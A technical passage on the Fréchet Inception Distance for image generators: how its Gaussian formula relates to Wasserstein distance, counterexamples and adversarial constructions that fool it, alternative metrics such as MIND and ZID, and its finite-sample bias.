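An affine map that reflects or rotates is not enough. Take an exponential variable with mean 1 and subtract 1, so that it has mean 0, variance 1 and a long tail to the right. Its mirror image has the same mean and variance, so the Gaussian formula gives 0. But the best coupling of the two only reaches a correlation of π²/6 − 1, or about 0.645, and squared W2 is 0.71. (Hamm and Korzeniowski state their equality result for stretches by negative factors as well as positive ones. This example contradicts the negative case.)

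Rotation can have the same effect. Four equally likely points at (±1, ±1) have mean zero and identity covariance. Rotating them by 45 degrees moves them to (±√2, 0) and (0, ±√2) without changing the mean or covariance. The squared distance from each original point to its nearest rotated point is 4 − 2√2, so squared W2 is about 1.17, while the formula again gives 0. However, Hamm and Korzeniowski tested several rotated distributions in the plane and often found the bound close to the actual distance.

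### Equal moments, different distributions

Let the true distribution be N(0, 1), and let the model toss a fair coin and output +1 or −1. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, so the Gaussian formula gives 0. The best coupling pairs the negative half of the Gaussian with −1 and the positive half with +1, which moves a point z by a distance of | |z| − 1 |. Squaring and averaging gives

E(|z| − 1)² = 1 − 2E|z| + 1 = 2 − 2√(2/π) ≈ 0.404

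Let the true distribution be N(0, I), and let the model set each coordinate independently to +1 or −1 with equal probability. Squared distances add over coordinates, and one can use the best coupling for every coordinate at once, so squared W2 is 0.404 times the number of dimensions. In 2,048 dimensions, the number of Inception features, squared W2 is about 828. W2 is then about 28.8, compared with a typical length of 45 for a vector drawn from the true distribution. The Gaussian formula still gives exactly 0.

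An error like this can reverse a ranking. Suppose a second model outputs N(0, 1.1²) in each coordinate, so its only error is a standard deviation 10% too large. Its squared W2 is 0.01 per coordinate, and the Gaussian formula gives the same value. The coin-tossing model scores better, at 0, although its true squared distance is forty times as large.

Whether the loss grows with the dimension depends on how the distributions differ. Ansari and Rüschendorf give exact formulas for elliptical distributions with identity covariance, where the best coupling keeps each point's direction and changes only its distance from the centre. The table shows what these formulas give for two models whose mean and covariance match those of N(0, I) exactly, with the coin tosses included for comparison. The first model is uniform on a sphere of radius √d. The second is a Student-t distribution with three degrees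 of freedom, which has much heavier tails than a Gaussian.

| Dimension d | Squared W2, uniform on a sphere | Squared W2, Student-t | Squared W2, independent coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 2.65 | 4.04 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 34.8 | 40.4 |

The Gaussian formula gives 0 in all nine cases. A Gaussian vector in 100 dimensions nearly always has a length close to 10, so moving it onto a sphere of radius 10 takes very little. The lengths of Student-t vectors vary widely, because a single random factor makes all the coordinates of a vector large or small together. Many points then have to move a long way. (In one dimension the sphere consists of the two points −1 and 1, which is the coin toss again.)

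The loss also depends on how evenly the variance is spread over the axes. Ansari and Rüschendorf prove that, for two elliptical distributions and fixed Tr K, the loss is largest when all eigenvalues of K are equal. In 100 dimensions, the loss between a Gaussian and the Student-t distribution is 35% of the total variance when every axis has the same variance. When the variance along the j-th axis is proportional to 1/j², their bounds put the loss between 21% and 23%. The figure of 828 is therefore only an illustration, and the loss for Inception features has to be measured on real images.

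Squared W2 exceeds the Gaussian formula by at most 2 Tr K, because drawing X and Y independently is always a valid coupling and makes Tr C zero. For two distributions on the line with variance 1, this limit is 2. A model with rare extreme outputs comes close to it. Suppose the true distribution is N(0, 1) and the model outputs 0 except once in 10,000 draws, when it outputs 100 or −100 with equal probability. The model's mean is 0 and its variance is 100² / 10,000 = 1, so the formula with exact moments gives a perfect score of 0, even though squared W2 is 1.92.

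### A collapsed model

The Gaussian formula is exact when a model always produces the same output. Suppose the true distribution puts probability ½ on each of −1 and 1, and the model always outputs 1. The true distribution has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model has mean 1 and standard deviation 0, so the formula gives (0 − 1)² + (1 − 0)² = 2. Squared W2 is also 2, because half the probability has to move a distance of 2, and ½ × 2² = 2.

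The true distribution is far from Gaussian, but multiplying its values by A = 0 and then adding 1 gives the model distribution, so the condition for equality holds. It also holds for any other true distribution if the model always gives the same output. In that case only one coupling exists and its cross-covariance is zero, so the moments determine the cost. In the 100-dimensional example, where the plug-in estimate ranked a collapsed model above a perfect one, the Gaussian formula with exact moments gives 100 for the collapsed model and 0 for the perfect one.

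When a model collapses only partially, the formula usually understates the distance only slightly. Suppose the true distribution has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each of the two points, and the model reproduces only the cluster around 1. The formula gives 1.82, and squared W2 is about 1.85. The values are close because most of the model's error is in its mean and variance, which the formula takes into account.

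### Comparing variances axis by axis

A full covariance matrix is expensive in high dimensions. A cheaper method is to choose a set of perpendicular axes, measure the standard deviation of both distributions along each one, and add up the squared differences:

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Σᵢ (σᵢ − σ′ᵢ)²

If both covariance matrices have these axes as eigenvectors, the sum equals the Gaussian formula's value. Pierret and Galerne score their trained texture model this way, using the eigenvectors of the true distribution's covariance matrix as the axes.

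If the model's eigenvectors are different, the sum is too low. Let the true distribution be N(0, I) in the plane, and let the model be a Gaussian whose two coordinates each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The coordinate axes are eigenvectors of the true covariance, and the standard deviations along them all equal 1, so the comparison gives 0. But the model's variance is 1.9 along one diagonal and 0.1 along the other. The full Gaussian formula gives

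(√1.9 − 1)² + (√0.1 − 1)² = 0.14 + 0.47 = 0.61

With many pixels, a pixel-by-pixel comparison can miss a squared distance larger than the true distribution's total variance. Suppose the true distribution has 100 independent standard Gaussian pixels, for a total variance of 100, and the model draws one standard Gaussian value and copies it to all 100. The model's variance is correct at every pixel, so a pixel-by-pixel comparison gives 0. The Gaussian formula gives 2 × 100 − 2 × √100 = 180, which is the exact squared W2 because both distributions are Gaussian.

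The axis-by-axis sum never exceeds the true squared W2 distance. Any coupling of two random vectors also couples each pair of corresponding coordinates. After subtracting the means, coordinate i contributes at least (σᵢ − σ′ᵢ)² to the mean squared distance, by Fréchet's identity with r = 1. Applying this to two Gaussians with the given means and covariances shows that the sum is also at most the Gaussian formula. *Independent Elliptical Distributions Minimize Their W2 Wasserstein Distance from Independent Elliptical Distributions* (2020) derives the bound along the eigenvectors of the first covariance matrix. It also shows that the bound equals squared W2 when the two distributions belong to the same elliptical family and have the same axes.

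The axis-by-axis value depends on the choice of axes. In the example with correlation 0.9, measuring along the diagonals instead of the coordinate axes gives 0.61, which equals the full formula. In general, the eigenvectors of A are the best axes, because the map A only stretches along them and the axis-by-axis value therefore equals the full formula. *On lower bounds for the L2-Wasserstein metric in a Hilbert space* (Cuesta-Albertos, Matrán-Bea and Tuero-Diaz, 1996) studies lower bounds on W2 that depend on the chosen axes, and identifies the most accurate axes for one class of bounds in finite dimensions. However, finding the eigenvectors of A requires both full covariance matrices, and with those one can compute the Gaussian formula directly.

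### What the feature map changes

FID applies the Gaussian formula to features instead of images. Suppose the feature map φ never stretches a distance by more than a factor L:

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all images x and x′

Take the best coupling of the true images with the model's images, and pass both images of every pair through φ. The result is a coupling of the two feature distributions, and its mean squared distance is at most L² times the original one. A better coupling of the features may exist, but not a worse minimum. Adding Gelbrich's bound gives

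FID with exact moments ≤ squared W2 between features ≤ L² × squared W2 between images

*A Latent Distribution Perspective on Evaluating and Improving Latent Generative Models* uses this chain for models that work with compressed images. In such a system, an encoder turns each image into a shorter vector called a *latent*, a generative model learns to produce new latents, and a decoder turns latents back into images. The paper distinguishes two FIDs, both measured against real images. Reconstruction FID (rFID) uses images that have gone through the encoder and decoder, while generation FID (gFID) uses images decoded from newly generated latents. A third quantity, Latent-FD, is the Gaussian formula applied to the encoder's latents and the generated ones. The paper proves that

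√gFID ≤ √rFID + L √Latent-FD

where L is now the product of the largest stretching factors of the decoder and the Inception network. The triangle inequality for the fitted Gaussians gives a first term of √rFID and a second term that compares reconstructed with generated images. The chain above then limits the second term to L times the W2 distance between the two latent distributions.

Only the last step, which replaces this W2 distance with √Latent-FD, requires Gaussian latents. Without that assumption, Latent-FD may be smaller than squared W2, so the replacement could make the inequality false. The coin toss is a counterexample. Let the encoder's latents follow N(0, 1), let the generated latents be +1 or −1, and let the decoder and feature map together output |z|. This map never stretches a distance, so L = 1. If reconstruction is also perfect, rFID is 0. Latent-FD is 0 as well, so the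 inequality would require gFID to be 0. But the generated features always equal 1, while the real ones have a mean of 0.798 and a standard deviation of 0.603, so gFID is 0.202² + 0.603² = 0.404.

A nonlinear feature map can therefore turn a difference in shape into a difference in means and variances, which the Gaussian formula measures. In this example, FID equals the squared W2 between the latents. For the same reason, FID can be larger than the value the Gaussian formula gives on the original data, even when L is 1.

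The paper also compared generators of different sizes on ImageNet photographs. Latent-FD fell from 103.64 for the smallest model to 91.55 for the largest, and gFID fell from 16.58 to 9.78 (without classifier-free guidance, which steers the generator more strongly towards the requested class). The inequality is consistent with this result but does not predict it, because lowering an upper limit doesn't force the value below it to fall. The limit is also less useful when L is large, and L has to be large enough to cover the pair of inputs that the network stretches most.

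A low FID doesn't bound the error in pixels. A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels has 196,608 values, which Inception reduces to 2,048 features. A continuous map from so many dimensions to so few must give some different images identical features. If a model replaced true images with others that have the same features, its FID would be 0 however large the error in the pixels. The feature map is meant to ignore some pixel differences between photographs. But when the true distribution is a known distribution over pixels, an FID of 0 doesn't show that the model has reproduced it.

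### The order of the four values

For exact moments, and with all distances measured in the same space, the quantities follow a fixed order:

axis-by-axis value ≤ Gaussian formula ≤ squared W2 ≤ average squared W2 between samples

The last inequality is the convexity result for the plug-in estimate. The table shows the order for the examples above. It uses samples of one draw from each distribution, so the average estimate is the squared difference in means plus all the variances. In the last row, the model tosses one coin for each diagonal and rescales the results to have variances of 1.9 and 0.1. Its covariance is the same as in the row above, and all four values differ.

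| True distribution | Model | Axis by axis | Gaussian formula | Squared W2 | Average between single draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1) | Coin toss, +1 or −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 2 |
| −1 or 1, equally likely | Always 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| N(0, I) in the plane | Gaussian with correlation 0.9 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 4 |
| N(0, I) in the plane | Rescaled coin tosses along the diagonals | 0 | 0.61 | 1.30 | 4 |

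The Gaussian formula can exceed the true distance when its moments are estimated from samples. In the earlier example with three draws from each distribution, the formula gave 0.50, while the true squared W2 was 0.29 and the squared W2 between the samples was 0.42. The formula exceeded the distance between the samples because its covariances included the n/(n − 1) correction. Gelbrich's bound applies to any two distributions, including two empirical measures, but the covariance of an empirical measure divides by n. Without the correction, the formula gives 0.42, which matches the distance between the samples exactly because the sorted points −1, 0.5 and 2 are a stretched and shifted copy of −1, 0 and 1.

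With exact moments, the Gaussian formula is a lower bound on squared W2, and the plug-in estimate is an upper bound on average, but the gap between them can be too wide to separate a good model from a bad one. In the earlier example with N(0, I) in 100 dimensions and 1,000 points from each distribution, the true squared distance is 0 for a perfect model and 40.4 for the model that tosses a coin for each coordinate. The Gaussian formula gives 0 for both, and the plug-in estimate averages at least 125.7 for both. The inner-product argument for the plug-in bound applies unchanged to the coin-toss model because every vector of 100 coin tosses has a length of exactly 10.

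## How large a difference can FID miss on real image features?

The Inception features that FID uses cannot be exactly Gaussian, because they are never negative: the network replaces negative values with zero before averaging them. In *Evaluating generative networks using Gaussian mixtures of image features*, Luzi, Ortiz Marrero and colleagues (2021) tested each of the 2,048 features separately on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between a sample's cumulative distribution and a Gaussian one. The test rejected normality at the 0.01 level for every feature, both in Inception and in three other image classifiers.

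In *Rethinking FID* (2024), Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues tested whether the Inception features of 30,000 photographs from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, were jointly Gaussian. Mardia's tests for skewness and tail weight and the Henze-Zirkler test all gave p-values of practically zero. The researchers weren't surprised, because Inception sorts images into 1,000 classes with a linear classifier on these same features, which should make the features cluster. Features from CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images, also failed the tests, so switching networks doesn't make the Gaussian formula exact.

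These results don't show how much FID misses. With 50,000 images, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects at the 0.01 level once the gap exceeds about 0.007, so a rejection can reflect a tiny departure. Non-Gaussian features also don't by themselves make FID inaccurate, because its formula can be exact for distributions of any shape. If a generator reproduced the clusters and the pile-up near zero, FID would miss nothing. Both groups later proposed replacements for FID. In 2026, two further papers constructed sets of features and images that match the moments of the real ones but are otherwise plainly wrong.

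### A perfect score from 4,096 points

Berthet and colleagues start from a target with mean μ and covariance Σ, where Σ has principal axes uᵢ with variances λᵢ. On each axis, they place one point on either side of the mean at a distance of √(Tr Σ), and give each point probability λᵢ/(2 Tr Σ).

Opposite points have equal probability, so the mean is μ. The variance along axis i is 2 × λᵢ/(2 Tr Σ) × Tr Σ = λᵢ, so the covariance is Σ. In the plane, with mean zero and variances of 3 and 1, the recipe gives (±2, 0) with probability 3/8 each and (0, ±2) with probability 1/8 each. For Inception's 2,048 features it gives 4,096 points, and the FID between their distribution and that of the real features is exactly 0.

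To see how wrong such a distribution can be, suppose the target is N(0, I) in 2,048 dimensions. Every point in the model distribution then lies on a coordinate axis, about 45.3 from the centre. The inner product of a Gaussian draw with the model point it is paired with is at most 45.3 times the draw's largest absolute coordinate, which averages at most √(2 ln 4096), or 4.08. Squared W2 is therefore at least 4,096 − 369 = 3,727. Squared W2 between two distributions with this mean and covariance is at most 4,096, so the formula misses at least 90% of the largest possible difference. For the coin-tossing model in the same number of dimensions, squared W2 was only 828.

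To find images with such features, Berthet and colleagues then took 4,096 copies of a single image and adjusted the pixels of each copy to bring its features close to one of the 4,096 points. The changes are invisible to the eye, so the paper magnifies them a hundredfold to show them. The table gives the share of each measure's starting value that remained after the adjustment. MMD is a distance based on a kernel function, and MIND, the paper's own proposal, averages one-dimensional Wasserstein distances over random directions.

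| Measure | Share left after the optimisation |
|---|---|
| Squared distance between the means alone | 2.6% |
| FID | 11.2% |
| MMD | 12.2% |
| MIND | 31.1% |

The set still shows the same picture 4,096 times, so none of the improvement in FID reflects better images. FID would have reached zero if every copy had matched its target exactly and been weighted by the right probability.

The experiment is stronger evidence against FID than for MIND. MIND also lost more than two thirds of its value, even though the attack targeted the mean and covariance, not MIND. The percentages are relative to each measure's own starting value, so they don't show whether the altered set would still score worse than a mediocre generator. In the N(0, I) illustration, the same construction would reduce MIND to below 1% of its starting value, because projecting the 4,096 points onto a random direction gives values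 that look very much like Gaussian draws. The 31.1% that MIND kept on real features therefore depends on those features and on how well the optimisation worked, and may not carry over to other data.

### Noise that scores better than photographs

In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) took 512 images of random noise, each 64 × 64 pixels, and changed their pixels by gradient descent so that the mean and covariance of their Inception features approached those of a reference set from ImageNet. The results still look like noise, but their FID was 24.7, while held-out ImageNet photographs scored 58.6. A repeat with CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, gave 31.1 for the noise and 76.0 for real images.

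The 58.6 baseline compares samples from the same distribution, so it consists entirely of sampling error. The noise images avoid part of this error because Chen fitted them to the reference set later used to score them, including its sampling error. The triangle inequality for the square root of FID shows only that the FID between the noise images and the held-out photographs is between 7 and 159. The experiment proves that noise can get a better FID than photographs against a given reference set, but not that a model producing fresh noise of this kind would score 24.7 against a new one. The weakness still matters in practice because researchers often score every model against the same training-set statistics.

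Another of Chen's experiments avoids this problem. Chen built an artificial two-cluster distribution of feature vectors with the same mean and covariance as real CIFAR-10 features. Each test drew new points from this distribution without fitting them to the reference sample.

| Points in each sample | FID, two clusters against real features | FID, real against real features |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 24.5 | 24.3 |
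| 25,000 | 2.00 | 1.99 |

The values in both columns fall because sampling error falls, and the artificial features stay at the baseline throughout. Collecting more images will not reveal the difference, because FID computed from the exact moments is zero. When Chen also gave the artificial sample exactly the same mean and covariance as the reference *sample*, FID dropped to 0.003 with 2,500 points, compared with 19.5 for real features.

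### How ZID detects the difference

Chen's alternative, ZID (Z-resolved Integrated Diagnostic), uses the same features as FID but compares pairs of points instead of moments.

1. Pool the real and generated points, and give every pair a weight for how similar its two points are.
2. Add up the weights of the pairs within the real sample, and separately those within the generated sample.
3. Work out what these two totals would be if the labels "real" and "generated" were random. Express a weighted sum of the totals, W, and their difference, D, as numbers of standard deviations from the values expected under random labels.
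4. Repeat this for three kinds of similarity: one based on the ranks of nearest neighbours, and two Gaussian kernels, one wide and one narrow. This gives six standardised values.
5. Convert each value to a two-sided Gaussian tail probability and sort these from smallest to largest, r₁ to r₆. The score is −log of the smallest of the six numbers 6rᵢ/i, or 0 if they all exceed 1.

One extreme value among the six is enough for a high score, regardless of the other five. W responds mainly to shifts in location, and D to changes in spread, especially in high dimensions. D is negative when the generated points are too similar to each other, so ZID can use its sign to indicate too little variety, which no distance can do. A separate permutation test checks whether the two samples differ at all.

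For the two-cluster features with 2,000 points, the median ZID score was 84.3, compared with 0.32 between two real samples, and the test detected the difference in all 20 repetitions. The noise images scored 17.2 and the held-out photographs 0.86. Inception's features therefore contain the information that separates noise from photographs, but FID loses it by using only their mean and covariance.

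The ZID score depends on the sample size and has no units, so a value of 84.3 shows that the difference is unmistakable at n = 2,000 but doesn't measure how far the features would have to move.

### Which differences FID puts in the right order

Chen also altered real CIFAR-10 features in eight ways, with increasing severity. This is a known-distribution experiment in feature space, because the experimenter knows which version is worse. For each alteration, Chen drew 100 pairs of comparisons, each with one mild and one severe version, and counted how often a measure gave the severe version a value at least as high as the mild one. The table includes the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which applies a kernel distance to the same features.

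| Alteration | FID | KID | ZID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of the mean | 98% | 100% | 99% |
| Linear dependence between features | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Noise in directions where real features hardly vary | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Diversity collapse | 27% | 64% | 100% |
| Nonlinear dependence | 45% | 61% | 92% |
| Skewness | 50% | 61% | 100% |
| Heavier or lighter tails | 52% | 48% | 100% |
| Two clusters | 55% | 59% | 83% |

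For the last four rows, Chen restored the original mean and covariance after making the change. FID then does no better than chance at detecting the change, and a larger sample would not help.

The 27% for diversity collapse instead comes from the small samples, which had only 200 points each, in features reduced to 128 dimensions. Chen simulated collapse by pulling all the features towards their mean. If this multiplies each deviation by c, with c between 0 and 1, and T is the total variance, the Gaussian formula with exact moments gives (1 − c)²T, which always ranks a stronger collapse as worse.

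With so few points, the two sample covariances differ by chance even when both samples are real. As a result, the value of Tr K for these two covariances (K is the matrix from the proof of Gelbrich's bound) is smaller than T. Shrinking the second sample by c changes FID to roughly

(1 + c²)T − 2c Tr K

This is lowest at c = Tr K/T, which is below 1. A slightly collapsed sample therefore scores better than an honest one.

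Chen's results with all 2,048 features and 2,500 points fit this formula. FID was 19.50 without shrinking and 19.43 at c = 0.9, which implies that T is about 188 and Tr K about 178, with the lowest FID near c = 0.95. With these values, the formula gives 23.1 at c = 0.8 and 23.3 at c = 1.1, and Chen found nearly equal values at those two settings. With 200 points, chance differences matter more. Scaling up Chen's baseline for the 128-dimensional features puts the lowest FID near c = 0.9, so FID would fall as the collapse increased to about 10%.

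Larger samples mostly fix this. Chen compared 5,000 faces from StyleGAN2-ADA, a GAN, with another 5,000 from the same model with its input noise increasingly restricted, which reduces variety. FID rose from 5.97 with no restriction to 6.97, 22.13 and 57.89 as the restriction tightened. So the 27% is a reason to avoid computing FID from a few hundred images, but it is weak evidence about FID as usually computed, with 50,000.

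The estimate of T also gives an upper bound on how much FID can miss. If a model's features have the same mean and covariance as the real CIFAR-10 features, squared W2 between the two distributions is at most 2T, or about 376 on Chen's scale. FID computed from exact moments is 0 for every such model. For comparison, the sampling error between two sets of 2,500 real images is 19.5.

MIND and ZID are alternatives to FID, and each does well in the tests in the paper that proposes it. Chen also ran the ranking experiment on MIND. Averaged over the eight alterations, MIND ordered 84% of the pairs correctly, compared with 97% for ZID and 66% for FID. MIND's worst result was 51%. Four of the eight alterations leave the mean and covariance unchanged, so Chen's choice of alterations was bound to make FID look poor.

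### Do real generators make errors of this kind?

In FID's defense, nobody trains a generator to produce noise with the right covariance. Ordinary failures usually change the mean or the covariance, and FID detects many of them well. When Chen removed two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, FID detected the loss in 93% of trials with 200 points per sample, and ZID in 85%. When half of Tiny-ImageNet's 200 classes were missing, FID detected the loss in 94% of trials and ZID in 80%. Leaving out a class moves the mean and removes the variance between that class and the others, so the first two moments are enough to reveal it.

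Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, split a real generator's FID into contributions from separate directions in feature space. They apply the linear map A from the proof of Gelbrich's bound to the reference features and measure the mean squared movement along each of a set of perpendicular directions, and these values add up to FID. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model, FID against COCO was 14.6, and one direction out of 2,048 contributed 24% of it. The difference along this direction is mainly a shift of the mean towards images with a single subject and a simpler composition than COCO photographs.

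This also helps explain why FID sometimes disagrees with people. Jayasumana and colleagues compared the text-to-image model Muse with a version that they stopped early. Raters preferred the full model in 92.5% of comparisons, but its FID was worse, at 21.40 against 18.42. Lee and Kim found that running Stable Diffusion for more steps improved a score trained to predict human preferences but raised FID, and two thirds of the rise lay along the direction for simple compositions. These cases don't show that FID measured the distance wrongly, because better-looking images can be farther from COCO, and being farther away is an error when the aim is to reproduce a known distribution.

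Chen's tests on pretrained generators varied the strength of classifier-free guidance. Too little guidance gives diffuse, unrealistic images, and too much gives near-copies of a few typical ones. For DiT-XL/2, a diffusion model, Chen generated 500 images at each setting for each of six ImageNet classes. FID was lowest at a guidance of 2 in all six classes and rose on both sides, so it detected both failures but did not distinguish them. In one class, FID was 121.0 at a guidance of 1 and 121.3 at 8, while recall, the share of real images that have generated images nearby, fell from 0.73 to 0.11. ZID indicated too much spread at 1 and too little at 2, 4 and 8 in every class. It also switched from too much to too little for a second model, SiT-XL/2.

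ZID and FID ranked different settings best in two of the six classes. In both classes, ZID and KID ranked a guidance of 1 best. The true distances are unknown here, so we cannot tell which measure was right. The difference may be partly because FID gives better scores to slightly contracted features when the sample is small, and 500 images is far fewer than the 2,048 features.

The reply has also become weaker, because researchers now do train generators to match moments. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) further train a finished generator to reduce the value of the Gaussian formula itself. They keep running averages of the feature moments, so each training step needs only about a thousand new images. Using Inception features, they reached an FID of 0.72 on ImageNet, lower than the 1.68 that real validation images score against the same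 training set.

A generator can thus score better than real images on FID even when people can still tell the two apart. Yang and colleagues showed raters grids of real images beside grids from a generator that was trained on three networks' features and had an FID of 0.77. The raters chose the real images more often. In a stress test with a learning rate 100 times higher than usual, FID improved from 3.31 to 2.09 while the images developed obvious artefacts and unnatural colours.

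Yang and colleagues check their models by applying the Gaussian formula to features from six networks, dividing each result by the value for real validation images, and averaging the six ratios. Training on Inception alone improved this average for one small generator, from 13.70 to 10.66, and worsened it for another, from 15.65 to 22.48. The second comparison isn't quite fair, because the original model used 50 denoising steps and the retrained one used a single step. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *AdvFD* by following a single-step model through training. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, its Inception ratio improved by 29.4% and its CLIP ratio worsened by 8.5%. They also learned one fixed noise pattern that visibly damages a generator's images when added to all of them, but lowers FID from 3.31 to 2.56.

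The CLIP ratio also uses only means and covariances, so the decline it showed need not involve higher moments. Inception's features may not respond to that damage, in which case a better distance on the same features wouldn't detect it either. That explanation doesn't apply to Chen's noise images, which ZID separated from photographs using Inception features alone.

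## What does a finite sample do to FID?

The Gaussian formula never exceeds squared W2 when the means and covariances are exact. But FID uses estimates of the model's mean and covariance from a finite set of images, and the errors in these estimates push FID upward.

A one-dimensional example shows why finite samples give even a perfect model a positive FID. If the true distribution and the model are both N(0, 1), the correct value is 0. But a sample from each will have slightly different means, a and a′, and standard deviations, s and s′, so the formula gives (a − a′)² + (s − s′)². Neither term can be negative, so the errors do not cancel over repeated samples. With n draws from each distribution, the two terms average about 2/n and 1/n, respectively.

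The upward bias occurs even if the model is imperfect or the features are not Gaussian. The Gaussian formula uses the cross-covariance matrix C with the largest trace, subject to the condition that no weighted sum of coordinates has negative variance. If we repeat the evaluation many times and find this C for each pair of sample covariances, the average C meets the same condition for the average covariances. These averages are the true covariances if each sample covariance includes the n/(n − 1) correction. The largest trace allowed by the true covariances is therefore at least as large as the average trace over the samples. Since the formula subtracts the trace, sampling error in the covariances cannot lower the average estimate. Errors in the two sample means raise it by (Tr Σ₁ + Tr Σ₂)/n.

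### The size of the bias

Take two samples of n points, both from N(0, I) in d dimensions, and let Δ be the difference between their covariance matrices. Kubaty, Tabor and Struski (2026), in *Same Tokenizer, Better Tokens*, derive an approximation to the covariance part of the formula when Δ is small:

covariance part ≈ ½ Σᵢⱼ Δᵢⱼ² / (νᵢ + νⱼ)

Here νᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal axis, and the sum covers every entry of Δ. The terms that are linear in Δ cancel, which leaves only squares. For N(0, I) every ν is 1, so the covariance part is a quarter of the sum of all the squared entries. The rest is counting:

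1. An off-diagonal entry of one sample covariance is an average of n products of two independent standard Gaussians. Each product has variance 1, so the entry has variance 1/n. A diagonal entry averages squares, which have variance 2, so its variance is 2/n.
2. Subtracting two independent sample covariances doubles these variances to 2/n and 4/n.
3. There are d(d − 1) off-diagonal entries and d diagonal ones, so the squared entries of Δ add up to 2d(d + 1)/n on average. A quarter of this is d(d + 1)/(2n).
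4. The two sample means differ by a variance of 2/n in each coordinate, which adds 2d/n.

The bias is therefore approximately

d(d + 1)/(2n) + 2d/n

With d = 2,048 Inception features and n = 50,000 points in each sample, the bias is 41.96 + 0.08, or about 42, so a perfect model would score about 42 instead of 0. Each off-diagonal covariance is accurate to about 0.004, but the covariance matrix has 2.1 million distinct entries and their errors add up. Getting the bias below 1 would take about 2.1 million points in each sample.

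Chen and colleagues tested the calculation on a larger Gaussian example, with 5,000 dimensions and a true squared distance of 5. They used the exact moments of one distribution and 100,000 samples from the other. The estimates averaged 37.86, which is 32.9 too high, close to the excess of 32.7 predicted by the leading term of the expansion. The standard deviation over 50 trials was only 0.014, so repeated runs give nearly the same wrong value, as they do for the plug-in Wasserstein distance in high dimensions.

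### Why real features have a smaller bias

FID between two sets of real photographs is much lower than the formula for N(0, I) predicts. In *What FID Hides*, Chen's baseline for CIFAR-10 features was 1.99 with 25,000 images in each sample. At that sample size, the bias for N(0, I) in 2,048 dimensions is 84.

Much of the gap comes from a difference in scale. The bias is a squared distance, so it grows in proportion to the variance of the features. The CIFAR-10 features have a total variance of about 188, whereas N(0, I) has 2,048. If the 188 were spread evenly over all 2,048 axes, the bias would be 7.7.

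The rest comes from how unevenly the variance is spread. For Gaussian features with total variance T, the same counting gives

bias ≈ (1/n) [ Σᵢ﹤ⱼ 2νᵢνⱼ/(νᵢ + νⱼ) + 3T ]

Each pair of axes contributes the harmonic mean of its two variances, which is never more than twice the smaller one. A pair therefore contributes almost nothing if either variance is tiny, as is the case for most pairs of Inception axes. If the total variance T is spread evenly over k axes, the expression becomes T(k + 5)/(2n), so going from 2,048 axes to 100 with the same T reduces the bias by a factor of almost 20. The CIFAR-10 baseline corresponds to a k of about 520, but this is only a rough equivalent because the features are not Gaussian and heavy tails make sample covariances noisier.

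The leading term falls as 1/n, however the variance is spread. Scaling Chen's baseline of 24.3 with 2,000 images by this law gives 1.94 with 25,000, within 3% of the observed 1.99. The agreement is better than one could expect from the theory, which assumes more images than features. Kubaty and colleagues checked the same law on a generator by splitting its 50,000 images into subsets of 25,000, 10,000 and 5,000. Their predictions of how much FID would rise in the smaller sets were 2% to 4% too low.

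### Known distributions that FID ranks wrongly

*Demystifying MMD GANs* (Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues, 2018) uses known distributions to show that FID's finite-sample bias can change the ranking of models, because the bias differs between them. A bias that was the same for every model would make FID hard to interpret but leave rankings intact.

In the paper's first example, the true distribution is the one-dimensional normal N(0, 1). One model reproduces it exactly, and the other has a standard deviation of 1 − 1/m, where m is the number of samples from each model. With m = 10, the second model's standard deviation is 0.9 and its true squared distance is 0.01. But its estimated squared distance averages 0.140, compared with 0.155 for the exact model, because the reduction in sampling error from being narrower is larger than its true error. The same effect gives slightly collapsed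 models better FID scores when samples are small.

The second example has 2,048 dimensions. To imitate Inception features, Bińkowski and colleagues drew Gaussian vectors and replaced the negative values with zero. The means and covariances of the resulting vectors have explicit formulas, so the true FID can be computed. The Gaussian for the true distribution has mean 1 and variance 1 in every coordinate. Model A's Gaussian has mean 0 and variance 1. Model B's Gaussian has mean 1, but its coordinates are correlated and have variances of about 3.4.

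| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True FID | 1,123.0 | 1,114.8 |
| Estimate with 50,000 samples (± standard deviation) | 1,133.7 ± 0.2 | 1,136.2 ± 0.5 |
| Estimate with 100,000 samples (± standard deviation) | 1,128.0 ± 0.1 | 1,126.4 ± 0.4 |

Model B is closer to the truth, but with 50,000 samples its bias is 21.4 and model A's is 10.7, a difference larger than the true gap of 8.2. FID ranked the models incorrectly in all 100 trials at that sample size, and correctly in all 100 with 100,000 samples. Since the bias shrinks as 1/n, the ranking should switch at around 65,000 samples. The expansion also explains the size of the bias. It predicts 10.6 for model A, whose coordinates are independent.

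Both models had the same number of samples, and the comparison used the exact moments of the true distribution. Neither precaution helped.

### Why no estimator is always unbiased

The obvious response is to look for a better estimator. Bińkowski and colleagues prove that none can be unbiased for every distribution.

Let the true distribution be N(0, 1). Suppose the model draws from N(2, 1) with probability α and from N(0, 1) otherwise. The model's mean is 2α and its variance is 1 + 4α − 4α², so the exact value of the Gaussian formula is

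2 + 4α − 2√(1 + 4α − 4α²)

No estimator that uses n independent draws can be unbiased for every α. Each draw comes from N(2, 1) with probability α, so the probability of any particular pattern of sources is a product of n factors, each equal to α or 1 − α. The estimator's average is a weighted sum of these products, so it is a polynomial in α of degree at most n. The exact value contains a square root and is not a polynomial in α.

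The proof does not rule out an unbiased estimator for features that are exactly Gaussian. It also does not rule out an estimator with a very small bias, because polynomials can approximate the square root closely. Bińkowski and colleagues recommend switching to KID, which has an unbiased estimator, but later researchers have tried to correct FID itself.

### Equal sample sizes and unequal biases

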